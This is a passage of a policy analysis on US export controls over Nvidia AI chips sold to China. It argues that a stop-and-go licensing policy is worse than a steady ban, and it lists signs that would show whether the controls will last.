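People who want the controls written into law argue that an unpredictable policy is worse than either a firm ban or free trade. Each threatened ban gives Chinese companies a reason to stockpile chips and support domestic suppliers, and each reversal lets them buy American chips anyway. Their stockpile of foreign memory chips is the clearest example of how they respond to a threatened ban.

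Lutnick, Sacks and Huang, by contrast, have defended licensed sales by arguing that Chinese companies will keep depending on American chips if they keep buying them. Huang says such sales preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes. BIS can also adjust the limit as Huawei improves, so that Nvidia always offers chips slightly better than the Chinese alternative.

Licensing makes Chinese companies dependent on American chips only if they trust it to continue, and Washington damages that trust whenever it uses the licences as a threat. Suppose it costs a company $50 million to adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $500 million if it had not done so. Adapting then makes sense once the company thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 10%. With a reliable supply of American chips, it might never adapt. But Washington barred the H20 and then allowed it,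 and later allowed the H200, which Nvidia then withdrew. After that, few managers would put the risk below 10%.

The order for 3 million graphics cards shows that Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia after all these reversals. Adapting software doesn't increase the supply of Huawei chips, and companies can prepare for a cut-off while buying everything they can get. This dependence keeps earning Nvidia revenue, but it's hard to see what influence it has given Washington. In 2025 and 2026 Beijing refused chips that its own companies badly wanted, and the United States, not China, made concessions.

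Stop-and-go policy is therefore worse than a steady ban for anyone who wants to slow Chinese labs. Whether it's the worst policy depends on how many chips get through. So far China has had all the warnings but few of the licensed chips, because Beijing turned most of the chips away. Chinese labs would have gained far more computing power from unrestricted sales on the scale that McGuire feared. If Beijing released the Hong Kong stock and Washington allowed it, the case against stop-and-go policy would become much stronger.

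### Signs of a durable policy

The final text of the defence bill will be the first sign of whether the controls will last. A ban with no presidential waiver would be much stronger than one that officials can suspend in the national interest, because they can always say a trade deal serves it. Another sign will be whether BIS changes the January policy on the H200. Restoring the presumption of denial would make the Hopper halt the government's decision rather than Nvidia's. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on November 29 that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also promised more rigorous procedures for selling the next generation, but did not promise to refuse those sales.

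BIS could help outsiders judge whether the rules are as strict in practice as they appear by publishing how many advanced chips it approves for Chinese companies each quarter. Congress could pay for enough staff to check where the chips go. A Dutch or Japanese rule that remained in force after Beijing retaliated would be better evidence that the allies will keep their controls than a joint statement.

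Another cut in China's rare-earth exports would be the hardest test of the US commitment to the controls. Washington allowed H20 chip sales to China three months after the first cut. If Beijing restricted rare-earth magnets again in 2027 and American chip policy was unchanged six months later, Chinese labs would have good reason to plan for a lasting chip shortage.
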